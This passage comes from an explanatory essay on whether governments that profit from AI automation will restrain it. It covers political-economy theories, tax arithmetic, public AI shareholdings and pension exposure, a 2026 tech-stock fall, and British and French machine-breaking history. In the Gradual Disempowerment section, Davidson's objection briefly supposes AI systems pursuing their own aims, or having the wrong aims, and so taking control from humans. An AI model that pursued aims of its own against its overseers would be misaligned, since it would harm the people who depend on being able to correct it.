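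*As countries like the UK invest in AI to drive growth*, Durham University Business School's press release about the study, adds that the protected workers share the small profits in the second case. Saha and Roy find this outcome worrying and suggest that governments consider taxes on robots, better benefits and help for workers who have to change jobs.

On this theory, democracies restrain automation mainly when it isn't very productive. That would be a reasonable response to "so-so" technologies, which displace people and save little, although Roy and Saha find that governments in this situation can still allow too much automation or too little. The theory also implies that voters whose government profits from automation may want it to. If automation is productive enough, a government that refuses to slow it and pays out the surplus is doing what most workers would choose.

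The comforting half of the result assumes that the winning party carries out its promises and can collect the entire surplus from its owners. The other theories call both assumptions into question. A real government would have to go on paying redundant workers after the election, when it could spend the money on something else. If it tried to collect the entire surplus, Lindblom would expect the owners to invest elsewhere. However, Przeworski and Wallerstein found that a government could redistribute a great deal without losing investment once the right taxes were in force. This would be harder for a country whose firms rent their AI from foreign companies, because it would be unable to tax much of the surplus.

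### Self-interest that restrains too much

A ruler wants to stay in power as well as raise revenue, and new technology can increase his revenue while threatening his power. It may enrich people outside the ruling circle, or put large numbers of unemployed workers on the streets of the capital. Suppose a new machine would bring a ruler 5 in revenue but raise his chance of losing office by ten percentage points. If holding office is worth 100 to him, he gains 5 but expects to lose 10, so he blocks the machine even if it would make the country richer. If office is worth only 30, he expects to lose 3, which is less than the 5 he gains, so he allows it. Rulers who have the most to lose from dismissal are therefore the most likely to block useful technology. A foreign threat can make them less willing to block it, because a ruler whose country falls behind in arms or industry may also lose office.

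This ruler gains revenue from automation and still restrains it, so a government with a stake in automation may not always favour it. But his restraint does little for workers, because he slows whatever threatens his position, and that threat may be unrelated to how much harm the technology causes. He could allow a machine that ruins a scattered rural trade and forbid one that would cause far less hardship among printers in the capital.

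In democracies, organised professions might lead governments to restrain automation too much. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a single powerful AI regulator would give every threatened group one place to lobby. He names education, health care, finance, law and the media, which are among the strongest interest groups in American politics. They could ask for rules that slow the development of AI or make it less useful. They might, for example, seek a rule requiring a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with licensed work, and Ball cites a Nevada Senate bill on this point. He thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly because they involve political rather than technical choices.

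Ball expects AI companies to influence a regulator too, since officials who know less than the firms they regulate find it hard not to defer to them. He adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. This might change if, as *AI's Economy* argues, the concentration of capital has increased the industry's interest in regulatory capture. A regulator under pressure from both sides might end up somewhere in the middle, but its position would depend on the strength of the two lobbies and perhaps very little on the amount of displacement.

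Ball proposes his own alternative, in which competing private bodies certify AI developers under government supervision, and his main concern is the safety of advanced AI. The lobbying he cites involved legal services and the sharing economy, so it remains a guess how far the professions would succeed against AI. If they did, they would probably protect much the same people as the limit in Roy and Saha's model. Lawyers and doctors have licences and professional associations, which call-centre workers usually lack, and graduates who were never hired have no jobs to defend.

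### States that no longer need their citizens' work

In Roy and Saha's account, workers can lose their jobs and keep their political influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that this would last. They argue that AI could take away people's influence over the economy, culture and the state without a coup or a sudden jump in its abilities.

States have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, administrators, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their people. Governments invested in schools when they needed an educated workforce to compete economically, and they had a reason to extend political rights when they needed a motivated army. Even autocracies need most people to comply. In South Korea and Taiwan, economic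 growth required investment in education, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

Kulveit and colleagues think that a state's practical dependence on its citizens for taxes, work and military service may give them more control over it than elections, which are more visible. People easily overlook this dependence because they have never seen a modern state without it. If governments lived mainly on taxes on AI profits, they would have little reason to ensure that citizens were represented. People could still vote, but a strike or a refusal to serve in the army would do the government much less harm. Meanwhile, companies could spend part of their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion in favour of more automation, which would make them richer still.

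Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare governments that profit from automation to those of countries rich in oil or minerals. A government funded by taxes on wages collects more when its people are healthy, educated and employed, while one funded by oil can neglect them and collect just as much. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on states and companies. They expect firms to stop hiring junior staff first and later dismiss people at increasingly senior levels, until human work contributes little to anyone's income. They don't regard this as inevitable. They want developers to build AI that assists people instead of replacing them and to give ordinary people control over it, and institutions to become more democratic before the change is complete.

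The comparison with oil fits a country that exports AI services better than one whose AI companies sell mainly at home. An oil state can sell most of its oil abroad and prosper while its own people are poor. A company that sells to households at home loses sales when workers lose wages, and the government then collects less tax on its profits. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that this dependence on customers may also disappear. In their more extreme scenarios, most economic activity serves the needs of AI systems, and households buy a shrinking share of what the economy sells.

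None of this explains why governments have done so little so far. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60% of American output still goes to pay for labour, a share that has hardly changed in over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. The theory predicts what will happen as those shares fall. It matters to promises made today because the people relying on them may have much less bargaining power when they need to enforce them.

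Tom Davidson, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, raises several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes. He argues that people who own capital will still earn income from it even if nobody earns a wage, and that governments could tax more than half of any money AI systems came to earn for themselves. He therefore expects wealth and power to concentrate among a few owners, executives and officials. He finds it hard to see how those people would lose control too, unless the AI systems were pursuing their own aims. He considers such scenarios possible, but guesses that they are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

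That is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it hardly affects the argument about governments' promises. Davidson agrees that states would have less incentive to put citizens' interests first once citizens' work had lost its economic value. It makes little difference to a displaced bookkeeper whether the power she lost went to a machine or to a few hundred shareholders.

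Davidson also argues that people can respond to gradual disempowerment as it emerges, when they will understand it better and may have powerful AI to help. He takes this as a reason to leave much of the work for later. Waiting is safe if people notice the harm while they can still act. But in the outcome Davidson considers more likely, the people with the power to respond would be the ones who had gained from the change. He expects everyone to have an extremely strong incentive to act if everyone is losing power, but an elite that is keeping its power has no such incentive. The disagreement is therefore about whether the harm becomes obvious before workers lose their bargaining power, and neither side has evidence that settles it.

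### Rivalry between states

A government willing to keep its promise at home may still be afraid to restrain automation alone. In the earlier example, a believable restraint gave a country a net gain of 2. Suppose that a country restraining automation alone also loses 4 in business to a rival, which gains those 4. If both countries restrain automation, each gains 2. If only one does, it ends up 2 worse off than if neither had, while the other is 4 better off. Each government therefore does better by not restraining automation, whatever the other does, so neither restrains it and both miss the gain of 2. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's firms face the same problem when they try to agree to automate less.

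American politicians and AI companies have used competition with China as an argument against regulating AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and quotes Vice President JD Vance, who warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation argued that without it the United States would lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it didn't become law.

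Abiri accepts national security as the goal but argues that deregulation serves it only if moving faster produces a lasting lead, rules slow innovation significantly, and getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safeguards for a lead may soon lose the lead too. Well-designed rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. And because AI spreads easily, the dangerous capabilities that one country develops without safeguards soon reach its adversaries. He thinks the idea that deregulation makes a country safer persists because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

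Abiri writes about safety rules, and only part of his argument applies to automation. If AI capabilities spread within months, a country that slowed down could catch up later, so it has less reason to fear falling behind permanently. But the argument that good rules needn't slow an industry doesn't apply to a rule meant to slow it. A country can also profit from automating its offices without leading the world in AI research. If it held back alone, it would lose some output and customers for as long as it did so, however quickly the technology spread.

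Countries that face the same choice repeatedly can sometimes cooperate, because each can punish the other for breaking an agreement. Davidson thinks this would help the leaders of the main AI powers avoid losing control of the technology, partly because there are so few of them. An agreement to limit automation would also require each government to know how many tasks firms in the other country had automated, which is difficult to find out even at home. Many countries besides the leading AI powers could also take the business that a restrained industry lost.

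### What each theory predicts

The theories disagree mainly about timing, about which workers a government protects, and about what happens to compensation.

| Explanation | What governments should do if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural dependence | Weaken or abandon restraint between announcement and enactment, especially in a slump or where investors can easily leave | Governments press on although investment falls during the debate |
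| Time inconsistency | Announce restraint early and drop it after firms have automated, even if investment holds up, but keep paying compensation | Governments keep costly promises after displacement with no law, agency or reputation to hold them to it |
| Competition for votes | Allow highly productive automation and share the surplus widely, but limit less productive automation to protect skilled workers | Governments allow highly productive automation, share little of it and still win elections |
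| Rulers' survival and professional lobbying | Restrain whatever threatens insecure rulers or well-organised professions, even if it harms few people | Restraint follows the size of the harm, including harm to people with no organisation |
| Loss of dependence on citizens | Cut both restraint and compensation as work brings in a smaller share of revenue | Compensation stays generous as revenue shifts from wages to profits |
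| Rivalry between states | Restrain local services more readily than industries with foreign competitors | Governments restrain exporting industries without any agreement with their rivals |

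## What governments stand to gain or lose: taxes, shareholdings and pensions

Automation can make a government richer or poorer. Most rich countries raise more revenue from wages than from profits, so a treasury can lose money when a firm replaces a clerk with software, even if the firm and the country both gain. Governments can also benefit from automation through public shareholdings and pension funds, whose value tends to rise with the profits of companies that sell or use AI. The American government still has far more at stake in taxes on wages than in these investments.

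### The tax on one replaced worker

Suppose a worker earns 60,000 a year and pays 30% of it, or 18,000, in tax. Her employer replaces her with software that costs 20,000 a year, which adds 40,000 to its profit. At a profits tax of 15%, the firm pays 6,000 more. The treasury is 12,000 a year worse off, while the firm is 34,000 better off after tax. To break even, the government would need to receive about 35% of that after-tax profit as a shareholder or raise the profits tax to 45%.

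The example leaves out the supplier's taxes, benefit payments and wider growth. In the table, each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Change in the treasury's yearly income | Share of after-tax profit needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| As above | −12,000 | 35% |
| A domestic supplier spends the 20,000 on wages, which the government taxes at 30% | −6,000 | 18% |
| The worker draws 15,000 a year in benefits | −27,000 | 79% |
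| The worker finds another job at 40,000 | 0 | None |
| The worker finds another job at 60,000 | +6,000 | None |

When automation displaces workers, the effect on the government's budget depends most on their next jobs. A government that relies on wage taxes loses revenue from workers' lasting obsolescence, but it can gain from displacement if they quickly find work at similar pay. Even a minister who cared only about the budget would therefore have a reason to help them find such work.

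Wider growth could also make up the loss. If competition forces the firm to pass its whole saving on to customers, the extra profit disappears, but customers have 40,000 more to spend on other things. The government would have to collect 45% of that to replace the lost 18,000.

A government's budgetary incentives also depend on where the supplier is based. If an American company sells software that replaces a bookkeeper in Portugal and books the profit at home, the United States taxes that profit and Portugal loses the bookkeeper's income tax. Portugal's government then has a budgetary reason to restrain automation that the American government lacks.

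Even a public shareholding far below 35% can influence a minister, because the share price rises as soon as investors expect higher profits. Suppose investors value the firm at 20 times its after-tax profit. The extra 34,000 a year then adds 680,000 to the firm's value and 68,000 to the value of a 10% public stake, which is more than five years of the lost tax. At the same multiple, the lost tax is worth 240,000, so the treasury still loses overall. But the gain appears in this year's accounts, while most of the loss falls on later governments.

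### How a tax code can favour the machine

The tax on a machine can be lower than the official rate on profits. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, explain that companies can deduct both their equipment's loss of value and the interest on loans used to buy it. If the rules let them deduct the equipment's value faster than it wears out, the effective tax on equipment bought with borrowed money can be negative. They cite a Congressional Budget Office report on American law as of 2014.

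For example, suppose a machine costs 100, wears out in a year and brings in 108. At 10% interest, a firm that borrowed the whole price would owe 110, so without taxes it wouldn't buy the machine. With a 25% tax on profits and an immediate deduction for the full price, the firm saves 25 in tax on its other profits and borrows only 75. A year later it receives 108, repays 82.50 and, after deducting the interest, pays about 25.10 in tax. It keeps about 0.40, so the tax code has turned a loss into a small profit. The firm can deduct a worker's wage too, but the worker then pays tax on it. The lender may also owe tax on the interest, which would recover some of the subsidy.

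A government that writes such a rule presumably wants the investment more than the tax revenue, as the theory of structural dependence would predict.

### When wages shrink as a share of the economy

Korinek and Lockwood consider what would happen if AI could eventually do almost all paid work, which they don't treat as certain. A tax on wages can never raise more than the wages themselves, and people work less as the rate rises. In their model, a government can raise at most (1 − *α*)/(1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)) of output from this tax. Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls.

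If capital receives a third of income and *ε* is 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 50% of output. If capital's share rises to 90%, that maximum falls below 10%, even though the revenue-maximizing tax rate rises from 75% to about 95%. No government taxes wages at anything like these rates. This rules out the obvious response of raising the tax on the wages that remain.

Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that AI could increase output so much that total wages rise even as their share of output falls. In this example, output would have to grow more than fivefold to keep the maximum revenue constant.

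They recommend moving first to taxes on consumption, which people pay when they spend, however they got the money. To raise all its present revenue this way, the United States would need a rate of about 37.5%. This would remove much of a treasury's reason to protect jobs. In the example of the replaced worker, the firm's owners get 40,000 of her 60,000 and the supplier gets 20,000. If they spent all of it within the country, a tax on spending would bring in as much as before. If the owners saved half of their gain, the treasury would lose some revenue until they spent those savings.

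Korinek and Lockwood would also exempt businesses from any tax on tokens or robot services, because taxing business use discourages productive investment. A call centre that replaced its staff with AI would therefore pay nothing extra, whereas an automation tax is meant to discourage that decision. Korinek and Lockwood set out to raise revenue and mostly leave aside the case for discouraging automation. They mention work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who support steering technology towards tools that assist workers but find that steering stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

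In a later and more speculative stage, AI systems reinvest most of what they produce, and wages and household spending give the government little to tax. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax AI capital. They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, because a higher tax would give people more now and less later. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%.

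In that economy, people live entirely on the tax revenue. Slowing the growth of AI would cost citizens as much as it cost the treasury, so citizens and the government would no longer disagree about restraint. Citizens would depend completely on the government's willingness to pass the money on.

### What governments own and what they have only discussed

In the largest completed American deal, the government bought about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the government received no seat on the board. Trump says the stake has already made $60 billion, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. Even if he is right, that single gain is less than 1% of what American governments collect in taxes each year, assuming a GDP of roughly $30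 trillion and Korinek and Lockwood's figure of about a quarter of GDP for taxes.

The rest of the American portfolio is smaller than the headlines imply. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its number from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes these deals. Cato's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists only 15 of the 41 as closed, with four partly closed and 22 only announced. Even a closed deal may give the government only a warrant, a right to buy shares later. CBS News reports that the government had committed about $10 billion, most of it to Intel. The main targets are chips, critical minerals and nuclear energy, so apart from Intel few of the holdings depend directly on automation.

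Under a rule from January 2026, the government also takes part of the proceeds when companies sell certain AI chips to China under licence. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) puts this share at an estimated 15% to 20%. The treasury therefore earns income from sales that the government has the power to forbid.

Canada has announced that it will invest up to C$1.6 billion in the AI developer Cohere. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, the government will pay in stages, and Cohere must regularly report on jobs and investment in Canada. Canada also plans a C$500 million technology fund that could buy shares in smaller companies. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the Cohere deal gives Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". A shareholder with that kind of influence could in principle ask for restraint, but the reporting requirement covers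 Cohere's own activity in Canada and does not protect workers whose employers buy its software to replace them.

A much larger American shareholding is still only an idea. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give the government 5% of its shares (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A source told Reuters that month that Anthropic had held no talks about doing so. On 1 October, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that Trump had answered "I might" when TIME asked him about a stake in the two companies, but had flatly rejected nationalising AI laboratories. By late November, no deal had been announced. Trump had by then also mused about a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, though Mint found no sign of talks.

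Some foreign governments have gone further by investing in AI companies. MGX, a fund based in Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks With UAE Funds For $30B Funding*, funds from the United Arab Emirates have discussed investing up to $10 billion more in OpenAI. The Emirates would gain from automation in other countries, where they don't write the employment laws or support the unemployed.

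### Public funds and pensions

Many governments own AI shares without having decided to. A sovereign wealth fund that buys every share in a broad index now has a large investment in a few AI companies. Invesco's *AI in Sovereign Investing*, an asset manager's account of interviews at 90 sovereign wealth funds and 54 central banks, finds that the funds regard this concentration as the main risk of investing in AI.

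American states and cities have a similar exposure through their employees' pensions. The Equable Institute, a research group, estimates that state and local pension funds held between $578.1 billion and $706.6 billion of AI-related shares on 30 June 2026. That is 9% to 11% of their assets, according to UA.News' *Пенсійні фонди мають до $706,6 млрд в акціях ШІ*, which relays the analysis from Fortune. Nvidia was the largest holding, at $47.3 billion.

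When AI shares fall, these governments still owe the same pensions. Suppose a fund owes 100 and has 80, including 8 in AI shares. If those shares fall by 30%, the fund loses 2.4, which is only 3% of its assets, but its shortfall grows by 12%, from 20 to 22.4. Equable's director, Anthony Randazzo, warns that taxpayers may have to make up such losses or accept cuts in services.

The Nvidia shares that CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, held on 30 June would have been worth about $11 billion at the October peak and $5.8 billion on 20 November. Nvidia had dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 12 November, so the fall reflects more than fear of regulation. CalPERS had sold about two-fifths of its Nvidia shares in the first half of the year. A pension fund can reduce its financial stake in automation by selling shares, but a treasury that depends on the industry's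 taxes has a harder time reducing its own.

### The fall in technology shares after the 2026 elections

On 5 November 2026, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, the Nasdaq Composite index fell by about 5.5%. The narrower Nasdaq-100 lost about $2.5 trillion in value, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). *Democrats' election win spooks AI investors, hammering stocks* (2026) attributes the fall to fear of rules that would slow data centre construction. Gina Hinojosa, who had just been elected governor of Texas, had promised to halt new data centres. Democrats in Congress wanted to protect consumers from higher electricity bills and require independent testing of AI systems.

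IBTimes UK's *Tech Stocks Just Crashed by $2.3 Trillion Over Fears of Democrats' Promise* (2026) points out that nobody had yet changed a law. Investors reacted to a policy they expected, and Przeworski and Wallerstein thought reform was most likely to hurt investment while it is still only expected. A fall in share prices makes raising money for new data centres more expensive, but it isn't itself a fall in investment. The proposals that alarmed investors also concerned electricity, water and safety, so investors might react differently to a tax on replacing workers.

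Other explanations account for part of the fall. KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, notes that investors already doubted whether the industry's spending would pay off soon. Shares also rose the day after the election and fell only the following day. Traders' accounts strongly support a link to expected regulation, but nobody can say how much of the $2.5 trillion loss it explains.

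If the AI shares in state and local pension funds fell as much as the Nasdaq-100, which lost 6.4%, the funds lost between $37 billion and $45 billion that day. Such losses are a weaker deterrent than they appear, because pension funds in every state share them. If Texas halted new data centres and AI shares fell as a result, Texas would bear only a small part of the loss. The state has more to fear from losing the construction itself.

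The election is also evidence that voters with retirement savings in AI companies can still elect candidates who promise to restrain those companies, though it isn't conclusive because many voters were angry about the war in Iran and the price of fuel. A better test will be whether the new officials keep their promises after they take office in January or abandon them because of the market.

### One state as shareholder, customer and rule-maker

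Critics of public shareholdings worry about a government that owns a company, buys from it and regulates it. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the state is supposed to be a neutral referee, and that ownership gives the referee a stake in the teams. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asks who would get the contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. A Senate defence bill would let the Pentagon buy such stakes in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries until 2037. The committee behind the bill acknowledged a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption".

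A government also knows about its own regulations before other investors do. CBS News reports that Trump told CNBC he liked the idea of owning part of Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. A government that owned Nvidia shares and planned to restrict data centres would have to either sell first, which would look like insider trading, or accept a loss.

Most of these objections concern favouritism between companies. Owning the same share of every AI company, as Altman suggests, would give the government little reason to favour one over another. But it would worsen the conflict over automation by giving the government a strong reason to protect AI sales in general. It would do better to own equal shares in the firms that buy AI to replace workers. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, an owner of all those firms would profit from restraint.

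Refusing to own shares wouldn't make a government neutral. The US government held no stake in Nvidia when the company dismissed Huang, yet the White House was instrumental in reinstating him, according to CBS News. Trump argued that Huang's leadership was essential to staying ahead of China. Rivalry with China and the wish to protect the economy had already given his administration an interest in Nvidia's success.

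Defenders of public ownership reply that it gives citizens a share of the gains. Korinek and Lockwood add that it works as insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares earn little, but people keep their jobs and pay tax on their wages. If AI replaces most workers, wage taxes shrink as a share of the economy just as the shares become valuable. A shareholding also need not discourage investment, unlike a tax on the ordinary return to capital.

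In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke value a 5% stake in six leading companies at about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while their price rose by 10% a year, it would receive about $1.4 trillion over ten years. They think this is far too little for a country whose debt is on course to exceed $48 trillion. They want a permanent fund like Norway's, whose returns now contribute more to the national budget than oil does.

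Whether such a fund would protect displaced workers depends on who receives the money. Divided equally, $1.4 trillion would give each American about $410 a year for ten years, too little to replace a salary. But $800 billion would cover nearly three-quarters of the $1.1 trillion in wage supplements that Beraja and Zorzi calculated for workers in automated occupations. The fund could make a promise of compensation much more believable if the law reserved the money for people who lose their jobs.

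Owning the shares would probably make a government's promise of restraint less believable. If the federal government had owned that $800 billion stake on 5 November 2026, and the shares had fallen as much as the Nasdaq-100, it would have lost about $51 billion in a day. That is more than ninety times the 2022 budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance, and unlike Texas, the federal government would have borne the whole loss. The stake would also insure the treasury against losing wage taxes, which would weaken its reason to protect them. Keeping the shares out of the control of the officials who write the rules might reduce the temptation, but a fall in the share price would still leave a gap in the budget.

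Korinek and Lockwood mention another possibility, universal basic capital, in which citizens own the shares directly. A fall in AI shares would then not cause a budget shortfall. But every voter would own some of the shares, so a party that proposed to restrain automation would have to explain the drop in their value to the whole electorate.

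## The historical record: how Britain and France treated machine-breaking and factory work

The Industrial Revolution is the longest test of whether a government that gains from machines will restrain them. Between about 1760 and 1840, Britain became the first country to move much of its manufacturing from hand work to machines. Its government drew revenue from the growing trade and was at war with France for most of 1793 to 1815. In that period it repealed old limits on machinery and made breaking certain machines punishable by death. But in 1833 it limited children's working hours in textile mills and paid inspectors to enforce the limits.

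### From old limits to the gallows

In eighteenth-century England, workers who protested against new machines or lower pay often won. In *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, Horn (2005) finds that in many cases, perhaps most, officials made employers return to customary practice. A 1563 law let justices of the peace, the unpaid local magistrates, set wages. When weavers in the west of England rioted over pay cuts in 1726 and 1727, government commissioners took their side, according to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. Old statutes also limited who could work in the woollen trade, and one from the 1550s banned the gig mill, a machine for raising the surface of cloth.

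These statutes were the closest Britain came to a promise of restraint, but Parliament abandoned them once manufacturers wanted to use the machines. It suspended them in 1803, renewed the suspension every year and repealed them in 1809. One petition against this policy supposedly carried more than 130,000 signatures. In 1814 Parliament also repealed the general law on apprenticeship, and magistrates lost their power to fix wages.

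The Luddites began breaking stocking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811, in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. They mostly objected to how employers used the frames. Some hosiers employed untrained workers, paid wages in goods instead of money, or used wide frames to make cheap stockings that undercut better ones. In one attack that November, the Luddites destroyed a hosier's wide frames and left his standard ones alone. Over the following year they broke about 1,000 of the 25,000 frames in the region. In Yorkshire and Lancashire, they attacked shearing frames and power looms, which threatened jobs more directly.

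In early 1812 Parliament passed the Frame-Breaking Act, which raised the maximum punishment from fourteen years' transportation to death. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had when he began his campaign in Spain and Portugal in 1808. Horn puts the damage from the first outbreaks at perhaps £100,000 and counts more than thirty Luddites hanged in 1812 and 1813. The law had little immediate effect in the Midlands, where attacks continued for some weeks.

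### Why Parliament changed sides

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey explains why the British government came to protect machines. Rulers had often blocked machines that replaced workers, because they gained little from the machines and feared unrest. But in Britain, merchants and manufacturers who profited from machinery had gained political influence, and competition between states made it dangerous to fall behind. The displaced workers couldn't vote and weren't strong enough to overthrow the government. Parliament therefore had more to gain from protecting the machines than from protecting the workers.

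This supports the sceptical argument, but the repression of the Luddites is weaker evidence than it looks. Some Luddites raided houses for weapons, and a group in Yorkshire murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. Faced with this violence, a wartime government with no financial stake in the cloth trade might also have sent troops. The historian E. P. Thompson emphasised the authorities' fear of revolution, while others think that laws such as the ban on trade unions were mainly meant to help employers discipline workers. Both motives could have contributed to the more than 60 acts against collective action by workers that Parliament passed between 1793 and 1820.

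The repeal of 1809 is better evidence, because it came before the Luddites and did nothing to restore order. Horn notes that part of the elite and many small producers wanted to keep the old protections. Parliament was therefore choosing between groups of property owners, and it sided with the large manufacturers who were installing machines. Fear of the crowd is a weak explanation for that choice, though some members may have believed that free markets would benefit everyone.

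### France, where the government could not protect the machines

The French government also promoted machinery. Before the Revolution it attracted English mechanics to France, and a public office in Rouen bought English textile machines. On 14 July 1789, the day the Bastille fell, several hundred woollen workers broke past the troops guarding Rouen's bridges and wrecked machines in its manufacturing district. By the end of autumn, crowds in and around the city had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies, which let one person spin many threads at once.

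The authorities tried to repress the riots by hanging six people for an attack in August and placing cannon to cover the routes from the industrial suburbs. But officials in a revolution could not be sure of surviving the next riot. In Troyes, a crowd murdered the mayor, Claude Huez, in September 1789. Bread was scarce, and posters had also accused him of favouring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanical spinning, even though this put at least 800 people out of work. Manufacturers there abandoned plans to buy English machinery and turned to linen and expensive hand-woven cottons.

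The inventor Jacques Sauvade invested 5,000 livres in a metalworking shop near Saint-Étienne. When a crowd gathered, he promised to delay his improvements until people believed the shop would create jobs, and he handed the mayor two essential parts. The crowd dispersed, but by the next day the parts had disappeared and another crowd burned the shop. Sauvade spent two years asking for compensation and received 1,500 livres. He eventually moved part of his business to another region. James Hargreaves, the English inventor of the spinning jenny, also moved after mobs destroyed his machines, but he went to Nottinghamshire, which was notorious for machine-breaking. Horn takes this as a sign that English manufacturers could rely on the state to protect them.

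Both governments gained from machinery, so the size of their stake doesn't explain why France restrained it and Britain didn't. French officials had much more to fear from letting mechanisation go ahead. Their restraint ended when the threat did, and manufacturers resumed mechanisation around 1800, under Napoleon, when they believed the workforce was under control.

Horn thinks that fear of workers helps explain why France was about a generation behind England in technology by 1815. Earlier historians, including Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel, doubted that workers' hostility was a serious obstacle. War, smuggling and shortages of raw materials also held French industry back, and nobody can separate their effects from those of the riots. The result was not necessarily a disaster for France. *The Path Not Taken* (2012), a review of Horn's later book of the same name, reports his view that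 state intervention after the machine-breaking put France on a different path to industrialisation, and that the Revolution was on balance good for its economy.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

English farm labourers later came closer than the Luddites to getting rid of the machines they attacked. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying these machines, and the unrest spread across much of the country. Many of the threatening letters to farmers carried the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing.

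Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They located machines using agricultural surveys and advertisements in almost 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers, then compared these locations with more than 3,000 incidents of unrest between 1830 and 1832 across 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

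This difference alone doesn't prove that machines caused riots. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or something else might have encouraged both machines and unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to test whether the machines were the cause. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so a parish on clay was less likely to have a machine for reasons unrelated to its labourers' anger. Before 1830, parishes with heavy soil had about as much unrest as others.

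Caprettini and Voth estimate that a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than one with no heavy soil, after adjusting for differences such as population density. If the soil affected riots only through the machines, each recorded machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218/0.034). Comparing parishes directly, without using the soil, gives only about 0.4 riots per machine.

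The larger estimate probably overstates the effect of each machine, because most machines never appeared in the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those (11%) had advertisements mentioning one. If the records missed machines at that rate everywhere, each recorded machine would stand for about nine real ones, and the estimate would fall to roughly 0.7 riots per machine. That would still be a large effect, since the average parish had 0.3 riots. The evidence that the machines caused unrest is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much unrest they caused.

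Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land where villagers had kept animals. These comparisons don't rely on soil differences, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that displacement puts most pressure on a government when people have no other way to earn a living.

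Courts imprisoned 644 rioters and transported 505 to penal colonies, and 19 were executed. Yet Griffin finds that in many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the 1840s, partly because farmers who replaced them risked arson. An earlier working paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* claimed that technology adoption and patenting also fell for decades in the areas that had rioted. That claim deserves less weight because the published article omits it.

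### Magistrates who recommended giving up the machines

Some local authorities sided with the labourers over the machines. The Peel Web's *The Swing Riots in Norfolk, 1830* reproduces a notice in which magistrates in two districts blamed the disturbances on threshing machines and low wages, and recommended that landowners and farmers stop using the machines. At another Norfolk meeting, on 26 November, the High Sheriff, Lord Orford and most of the others present promised not to use threshing machines on their own land. The Spectator reported that one of them, Sir Jacob Astley, was pelted with stones on his way there and took refuge in a brewery.

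Ministers in London wanted local authorities to be firm. A royal proclamation in The Gazette commanded magistrates and sheriffs to enforce the law against the rioters. On 8 December the new Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, sent magistrates a circular telling them to resist demands for fixed wages and for an end to threshing machines. He argued that the machines were entitled to the same legal protection as any other property. Ministers and local authorities had disagreed before, in 1816, when Lord Sidmouth, then Home Secretary, blamed the spread of riots in eastern England on the sympathy of local authorities.

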